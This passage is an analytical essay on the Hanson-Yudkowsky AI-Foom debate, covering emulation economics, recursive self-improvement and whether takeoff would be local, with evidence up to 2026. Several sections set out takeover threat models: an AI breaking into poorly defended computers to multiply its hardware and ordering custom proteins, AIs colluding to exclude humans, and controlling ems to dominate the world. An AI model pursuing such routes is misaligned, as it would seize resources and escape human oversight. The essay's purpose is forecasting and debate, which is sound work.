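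"Emulations Go Foom" describes how the race to emulate a brain might run. Hanson reckoned that a project with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, which implies that success would be worth about a hundred trillion. Nobody could raise a trillion for it, because too many plausible people make crazy claims. Once an attempt cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. When one of them finally produced a sane and cooperative em, investors would put large sums into its rivals as well. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought the leader would be little more than a year ahead. It would spend that time cutting costs and start selling ems once they cost clearly less than the wages of some profession. The winner might make trillions, and its country might dominate the world as Britain once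 did, but he saw no way for the dominance to go much further.

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought Hanson had overlooked what a project could do with its own product. A team with affordable ems can copy its best engineer a million times instead of hiring. Shulman's "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" describes the result in terms that amount to one equation:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

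Here s is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving ems, and h is the amount of hardware. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises with s. If e grows in proportion to s, research doubles at a steady rate, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. If e grows faster than that, research explodes. If e grows only with the square root of s, each doubling takes longer than the last, though extra hardware still helps. Shulman expected an explosion once a government gave a project a large share of its country's server farms. But his argument depended on how fast e rises with s, which nobody knew, and Hanson expected the easy efficiency gains to run out quickly.

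Hanson accused Shulman of misunderstanding basic economics. He argued that a company that puts an em to work on research gives up the rent a customer would have paid for it, so its own ems are not as cheap as they look. James Miller, an economist who also wrote a guest post, added that a company with worse ems could borrow whatever it needed if investors expected it to profit eventually. Shulman replied that lenders need contracts that courts can enforce, and that no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

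Miller disagreed with Hanson about the politics. In "Billion Dollar Bots" he supposed that the first em would run very slowly on rented machines. A group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. Everyone would then see cheap ems coming years ahead, and the American and Chinese militaries might each neglect safety for fear of losing the race. Hanson thought both guests were predicting war only because they assumed everybody else would expect one. He saw ems as one more technology that lowers costs, quite unlike nuclear weapons.

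Hanson's own growth figures make this hard to accept. A one-year lead matters little in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but in one that doubles every month it amounts to twelve doublings, a factor of about 4,000. Leads might shrink as growth sped up. Hanson had suggested, though only as a possibility, that they last for a fixed share of the doubling time.

### Wages and evictions

Ems would be very productive and very poor. As long as an em earned more than it cost to run, somebody could profit by making another, and the copies would compete for work until wages fell to the running cost. According to IEEE Spectrum, that wage would cover the rent on a tiny body and a few cubic centimetres of space, a little power, an occasional spare part and a network connection, which is too little for a human to live on. People who owned land or businesses would do extremely well, because their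 wealth would grow about as fast as the economy, but people with only their labour would need help.

Shulman asked why the ems would accept this. In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" he imagines Google running millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. A new programming language arrives, copies of Bob learn it, and Google prepares to give the Alices' hardware to the Bobs. Millions of closely related minds know they are about to die, and most other ems expect the same fate soon. If they rebel, the human owners lose everything. If the owners can reliably prevent rebellion, a government could use the same method to control an army of ems and take over the world.

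Hanson answered in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that poor societies have often accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people, mostly without totalitarian government. He thought our horror at such things was a luxury of being rich. He suggested that owners might promise obsolete ems an endless retirement in a slow, cheap virtual reality. Otherwise they could fit em bodies with tracking devices, avoid retiring too many copies at once, hire only ems that had stayed calm in simulated revolts, or let other copies of the same mind own the hardware. He didn't know which method would work best but was sure something would.

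Shulman agreed that such methods might work, and said this was what worried him. Hanson compared them to repossessing cars and checking a job applicant's record. But a reference check doesn't let an employer put a copy of a worker through a staged rebellion and then delete it, so Shulman has the better argument. Still, control over ems gives a government control over the world only if its rivals are far enough behind.

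### Brain emulation in 2026

Two to six decades from 2008 is 2028 to 2068. Hanson's article cited a model of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex as impressive progress. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and a simulation based on it correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Later that year researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex of about 9 million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, but they built it from general data about mice rather than copying a particular animal.

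A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Hanson had warned that models of the neurons' parts might take longer to develop than the scanners and computers. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but they still cannot simulate everything the worm does. The diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience.

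The early end of his range now looks too early, while the late end is still possible. He was further off about the order of events. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky mainly discussed ems and hand-coded AI, but AI trained on huge amounts of human writing arrived first. Hanson's argument about wages still applies to any machine that can do most human work and is cheap to copy, whether or not it emulates a brain.

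### Near and far

A few days after his post on the em race, Hanson found a psychological reason to distrust dramatic pictures of the future. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope had just summarised their construal level theory in *Science*. According to the theory, people think about things more abstractly the further away they seem in time, space, social distance or likelihood. They might describe studying as reading a textbook if it is soon, but as doing well in school if it is further ahead. Students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to happen later. When judging a lecture further in the future, people focused more on how interesting it would be and less on whether the time was convenient. They also accepted longer odds for a bigger prize when a bet was further off.

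Hanson's "Abstract/Distant Future Bias" applies this to forecasts. He argued that when we think about the far future, we will be too confident, rely too heavily on theories and trends, and neglect practical obstacles. We will expect one great global conflict with a united and alien enemy, and overlook the possibility of trillions of odd creatures living mostly peaceful, ordinary lives. He didn't name Yudkowsky, but his readers could hardly miss the resemblance to Yudkowsky's views. He granted that a bias towards a belief doesn't make it false.

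Yudkowsky pointed out that reversing every part of a biased picture doesn't produce a true one. If people are too ready to imagine a future with nine particular features, it doesn't follow that all nine will be absent. Hanson's own picture, of a future with peaceful trillions, was as detailed as the one he was criticising.

The bias is at least as much a reason to doubt Hanson's forecasts. His growth modes describe a worldwide trend and leave out nearly all detail, which is how people are said to think about distant things. The em posts have too much detail instead. They describe tracking devices and the rent on tiny bodies, although Hanson himself had warned in June that errors accumulate quickly when people reason from imagined details.

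The psychological evidence has also become less secure. In 2015 Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. Maier and colleagues argued in 2022 that this evidence was greatly overstated because journals prefer to publish positive results. Calderon and colleagues (2020) repeated experiments on likelihood and did not find that people picture improbable events more abstractly. The evidence on distance in time has held up better. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021) registered their analysis in advance and found that people thinking a year ahead preferred slightly more abstract descriptions than people thinking a day ahead. Even if that effect is real, a slight preference in a questionnaire is weak grounds for dismissing a theory of AI.

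In "Test Near, Apply Far", from early December, Hanson recalled that companies used to ask him whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but told them to test the markets on questions that would soon have answers. He wanted the same rule for theories. Since anyone can invent a new concept to explain something remote, he argued, we should rely on concepts that have already worked where evidence is plentiful. This advice doesn't depend on the psychology of near and far thinking. The economics of ordinary growth meets his standard, but theories about jumps between growth modes don't, because the jumps are so rare. Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Underconstrained Abstractions", telling Hanson to ask whether other reasonable ideas fitted his data equally well.

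Yudkowsky also asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have prepared an observer for the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson answered that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and that this evidence might well not have been enough.

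## The AI-Foom debate

When Yudkowsky asked about that earlier observer, he and Hanson had been arguing for three weeks over whether AI would be another such break with the past. Hanson had stated the issue in "Setting the Stage", on 18 November 2008, as the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

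Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. They called a sudden rise in an AI's abilities "foom", or a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky had in mind a rise that would take weeks or hours and result in an AI that could soon produce technology humans would need decades to develop. The AI would gain these abilities through recursive self-improvement, which means improving the abilities it uses to improve itself.

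Most people now read the debate in the 2013 e-book, which replaces the word "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion". It also dates Hanson's post "AI Go Foom" to 10 November. That must be too early, because "AI Go Foom" quotes a post from 18 November.

### The protected level

Yudkowsky had sketched his argument in June, in "Optimization and the Singularity". It starts with two examples of what he called optimization processes, natural selection and human thought. He argued that in both cases the process had hardly changed while its products accumulated. Natural selection produced cats without being altered by them, and people invented writing and physics with much the same brains as the first farmers had.

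He called the unchanging part a protected level. Occasionally an innovation changed it, as when sex altered how selection worked and when science gave people better rules for thinking. He wrote that everything went faster after each of these. But an AI that understood its own code could rewrite the whole level. If it found a better way to store memories, it would then use that method in all its thinking, including its search for the next improvement.

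In a comment on "AI Go Foom", Yudkowsky compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. A labourer who pushes at a constant speed produces a straight line on a graph of distance against time. Now suppose the wheelbarrow's speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered. If x is the distance, x₀ its starting value and a a constant:

dx/dt = a gives x = x₀ + at

dx/dt = ax gives x = x₀e^(at)

Yudkowsky expected AI to improve faster than exponentially, because technology already grows roughly exponentially while human brains stay the same, and an AI could also improve its own intelligence.

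"Sustained Strong Recursion" illustrates this with a chip industry whose engineers are emulated minds running on the chips they design. Chip speed doubles with every 18 months of work the engineers experience. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. An endless series of doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky didn't think this would happen, because physics sets limits. He used the example to contrast a strong loop with the weak one in the real chip industry, where engineers also use computers. He guessed that giving them machines from ten years in the future would shorten their 18 months only to about 17.

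Whether a loop takes off depends on how many further improvements each improvement triggers. Yudkowsky called this number k, the symbol physicists use for the average number of new fissions each fission causes in a reactor. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly withdrew a control rod from a pile of uranium and graphite until k reached 1.0006. If k is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − k), or about 1,667, improvements, including itself, before the process dies out. If k is 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,156 rounds. Fermi's pile doubled its output every two minutes. Yudkowsky warned that with the same k but faster neutrons, the doubling can take a tenth of a second.

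Earlier self-improving programs had been well below the threshold. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, might make itself 20% faster, use the time saved to gain another 4%, then 0.8%, and level off at a total gain of 25%. Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb and even its rules for revising them. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before, but then it ran out of useful revisions.

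Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, because its returns would have to diminish at almost exactly the right rate for it to improve at a pace people could follow. The mathematics alone doesn't support this. If dx/dt = √x, for example, x eventually grows as the square of time, which is neither a stall nor an explosion. His argument about timescales was better, since a machine that thinks thousands of times faster than we do could improve along a smooth curve and still leave us no time to react.

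Yudkowsky also needed evidence that returns would not diminish sharply, and he took it from evolution. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, not a thousand times, and evolution did not take far longer to make each advance than the one before. Hanson thought a factor of four was far from enough to show this.

In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" Hanson compared the stall-or-explode argument to a start-up's pitch. The founders try many models of demand and find that nearly all of them predict either failure or billions in profit. They tell investors that even a 0.1% chance of billions makes the venture worth backing. But very few million-dollar investments have returned billions, however many models allow it. Yudkowsky pointed to Microsoft and Google as start-ups that had. Hanson agreed that things sometimes explode, but said that being able to model an explosion was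 little evidence that one would happen. He was right about that, but the record of start-ups matters only to the extent that AI resembles them, and Yudkowsky denied that it did.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the November exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve each other. It plans to keep the improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

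The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, and therefore better at building computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have seen so far ahead in such a promising field. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team hugely productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thought tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

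Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop lost gains in two places. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but had overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into working with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because the software could not help them have better ideas. A team that makes only 1% of the technology it uses also turns a 50% improvement in its own work into a 0.5% improvement overall. An AI could escape both limits by doing the thinking itself, nearly all of it in-house. This is a good explanation of Engelbart's failure. It also gives a way to judge later candidates, by how much of the work on the next version happens inside the loop.

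Hanson returned to his argument about small insights in 2010, in "Is the City-ularity Near?". He thought that minds, like cities, work because a great many details fit together. He pointed out that nobody expects a group of geniuses to discover a deep theory of cities and build one so good that everyone moves there.

Lenat had drawn a similar lesson from Eurisko. He decided that AI mostly lacked knowledge, and started Cyc, a long project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. In "I Heart Cyc" Hanson found this plausible. If Lenat was right, nobody could get far ahead with a clever design alone. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He suggested replacing its English words with random symbols and seeing what it could still do, a test that a chess program would pass easily. Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

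### Tested and untested ideas

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view beats detailed planning for most human projects, and that precise calculation works where every part is predictable, as with a moon rocket. For something really new, he recommended a "weak inside view": thinking through the causes and drawing only rough conclusions, where the evidence strongly favors one side. For example, he thought technology ought to advance faster if engineers thought a million times faster, but he wouldn't say by how much.

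Hanson denied that he was just extending trends. He argued that every comparison uses some features of a thing and ignores the rest. A hammer's weight matters if you have to carry it, and its conductivity matters in a thunderstorm. He preferred concepts from research on economic growth because thousands of people had spent decades testing them, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own.

In June Hanson had tried to test Yudkowsky's concepts against history. If changes to the protected level matter most, they should coincide with the biggest accelerations in growth. But farming and industry seemed to speed up growth about as much as the arrival of humans had, and neither looked like the result of a new way of thinking. Few early farmers could write, and writing did little for farming. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't considered farming. He said he was interested in how quickly new designs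 appear, which population figures may not show. If wolves became better hunters, the land might even support fewer of them. His reply was reasonable, but it left very little historical evidence that could count against his theory.

Yudkowsky did better when he examined Hanson's concepts in turn. He had said that economists didn't study where discoveries come from, but retracted this when Hanson and another commenter pointed him to work on endogenous growth, which treats innovation as a product of the economy. After reading some of it, he noticed that one important model describes new ideas as combinations of old ones. The data, however, tested only the much weaker assumption that there are more ideas than people to pursue them.

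Then Yudkowsky asked which tested concepts would predict the progress of computer chips if the researchers were running on chips. Hanson offered a paper he had written in 1998. Yudkowsky objected that the machine workers in its model got cheaper but never faster. Hanson said that simple economic models normally combine the number of workers and their speed into one quantity of labour. Yudkowsky replied that nine women can't have a baby in one month. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because economists had tested their models on human workers, whose speed of thought barely varies. The models' good record is therefore weak evidence about what happens when that speed does vary.

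### One winner or many

Hanson mainly doubted that foom would be local, while most critics doubted that it would be fast. He had already argued in June that shared information and mutual dependence keep leads small. In "Friendliness Factors" he added that shared standards also shrink leads, and that leads grow when success depends on a few crucial choices. Humans left chimpanzees behind because useful genes can't cross between species, but among humans innovations also spread by imitation.

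Yudkowsky thought AIs would be more like separate species. AI projects in 2008 had incompatible designs, and no one could buy ready-made learned knowledge and plug it into a new program. He therefore expected that it would be much easier for an AI to improve itself than to sell the improvement to a differently built rival. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, but an AI might increase its hardware five-thousandfold in five minutes by breaking into poorly defended computers. He suggested that it could then order custom proteins over the internet and use them to start building molecular machinery.

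Hanson thought this required an extreme degree of intelligence. A week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. In "Shared AI Wins" he added that new technologies usually appear in many incompatible forms and then converge on standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

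Yudkowsky also argued that humans could lose out even if no single AI won. Many AIs might trade improvements, advance together and agree on a compromise that excluded humans, since nobody could upgrade a human brain to keep up. Hanson asked why such AIs would choose war over trade, and his 2009 post "Prefer Law to Values" gave a fuller answer. He argued that people choosing a country to retire to care less about sharing its inhabitants' values than about whether those inhabitants will respect their property. If AIs used the same law to keep peace among themselves and with humans, he thought, people could live well in a very strange world.

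But AIs much stronger than us would need a reason to keep protecting us under that law. Robbing humans might make the AIs' own property less secure, but they could avoid that by agreeing on a rule that protected only AIs. Without that reason, they would have to want to protect us, and Hanson would then be relying on their values after all.

He also suggested that developers could isolate their AIs, test their values and slow down as the AIs approached human level. Yudkowsky objected, as he had to Hibbard's plan, that a weak AI's good behaviour doesn't show how a strong one will behave.

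### After 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly dominate a much larger share of the world than those in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky, who supported it, led the audience vote by 45 to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards. The e-book appeared two years later with a long new report by Yudkowsky. In the report, he put the issue in terms closer to Hanson's, as the question of whether mental work on building better minds would yield enough improvement to sustain the next round.

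In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this in his favour, because a fairly simple design had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary. Hanson replied that simple general tools had long beaten people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. Go is one task with fixed rules, he argued, and an AI that could do most human jobs would need far more.

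In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would understand the problem better later and could meanwhile use the resources elsewhere. He reconsidered in a March 2023 post, "AI Risk, Again", after the release of ChatGPT. He still thought foom needed several unlikely things to happen together. An AI would have to find an unusually large improvement, its owners would have to miss what was happening, and its goals would have to change drastically.

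### The evidence in 2026

No single AI has yet gone suddenly from weak to overwhelmingly powerful, which slightly favours Hanson's view. If he gave such a jump a 1% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 10%, even proof that it would never happen would favour Hanson by only 99 to 90. If it did happen, that would favour Yudkowsky by ten to one.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had expected the kind of AI that arrived, which was trained on human writing. In December 2008 Yudkowsky ridiculed the plan of buying a huge computer and running the best neural networks on it. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right design could produce human-level intelligence.

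Hanson was closer to the truth about knowledge. He had told Yudkowsky that AI builders would need to inherit much of what humans had already worked out, and they now do this by training models on human text, although Cyc's handwritten facts played no important part. He was also right that developers would share learned content, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely. They now routinely download trained models and adapt them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, and the best freely downloadable ones are only some months behind.

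Yudkowsky was right that a machine able to do one difficult human job could probably learn many others. A single model now writes software, translates and does mathematics. Yudkowsky took Hanson to be forecasting instead a world of specialised AIs that could match a human only collectively, though he warned that he might have misunderstood him.

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky also said what would count against his view. He thought researchers with only partial insight might push an AI fairly smoothly up to the level of an average human while it remained unable to improve itself. He considered this less likely than foom, but it is close to what happened. He ruled out researchers then pushing the AI past very clever humans into the mildly superhuman range without it taking off. AI is now entering that range in some subjects, which is testing his prediction.

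The most direct evidence of how much AI development is done by AI comes from Anthropic, where in August 2026 AI was doing 26% of internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If these are shares of working time and people do the other 74% no faster than before, the whole would go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, even if AI did its share instantly. Engelbart faced the same limit. But the limit rises to ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%, so a steady increase in AI's share could produce a sudden increase in speed as that share nears 100%.

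People who expect an intelligence explosion argue, as Shulman did about ems, that a laboratory with one AI that is good at research can run thousands of copies of it, and that a better training method can reach every copy without anyone building a factory. Sceptics answer that the copies would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Laboratories depend on outside manufacturers for those chips, and new factories take years to build.

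Ideas also get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the usual pace of chip improvement took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This seriously undermines Yudkowsky's illustration, which assumed that each doubling would need the same amount of work. An explosion is still possible, because the supply of AI researchers might grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. With several laboratories so close together, though, more than one might take off at about the same time.
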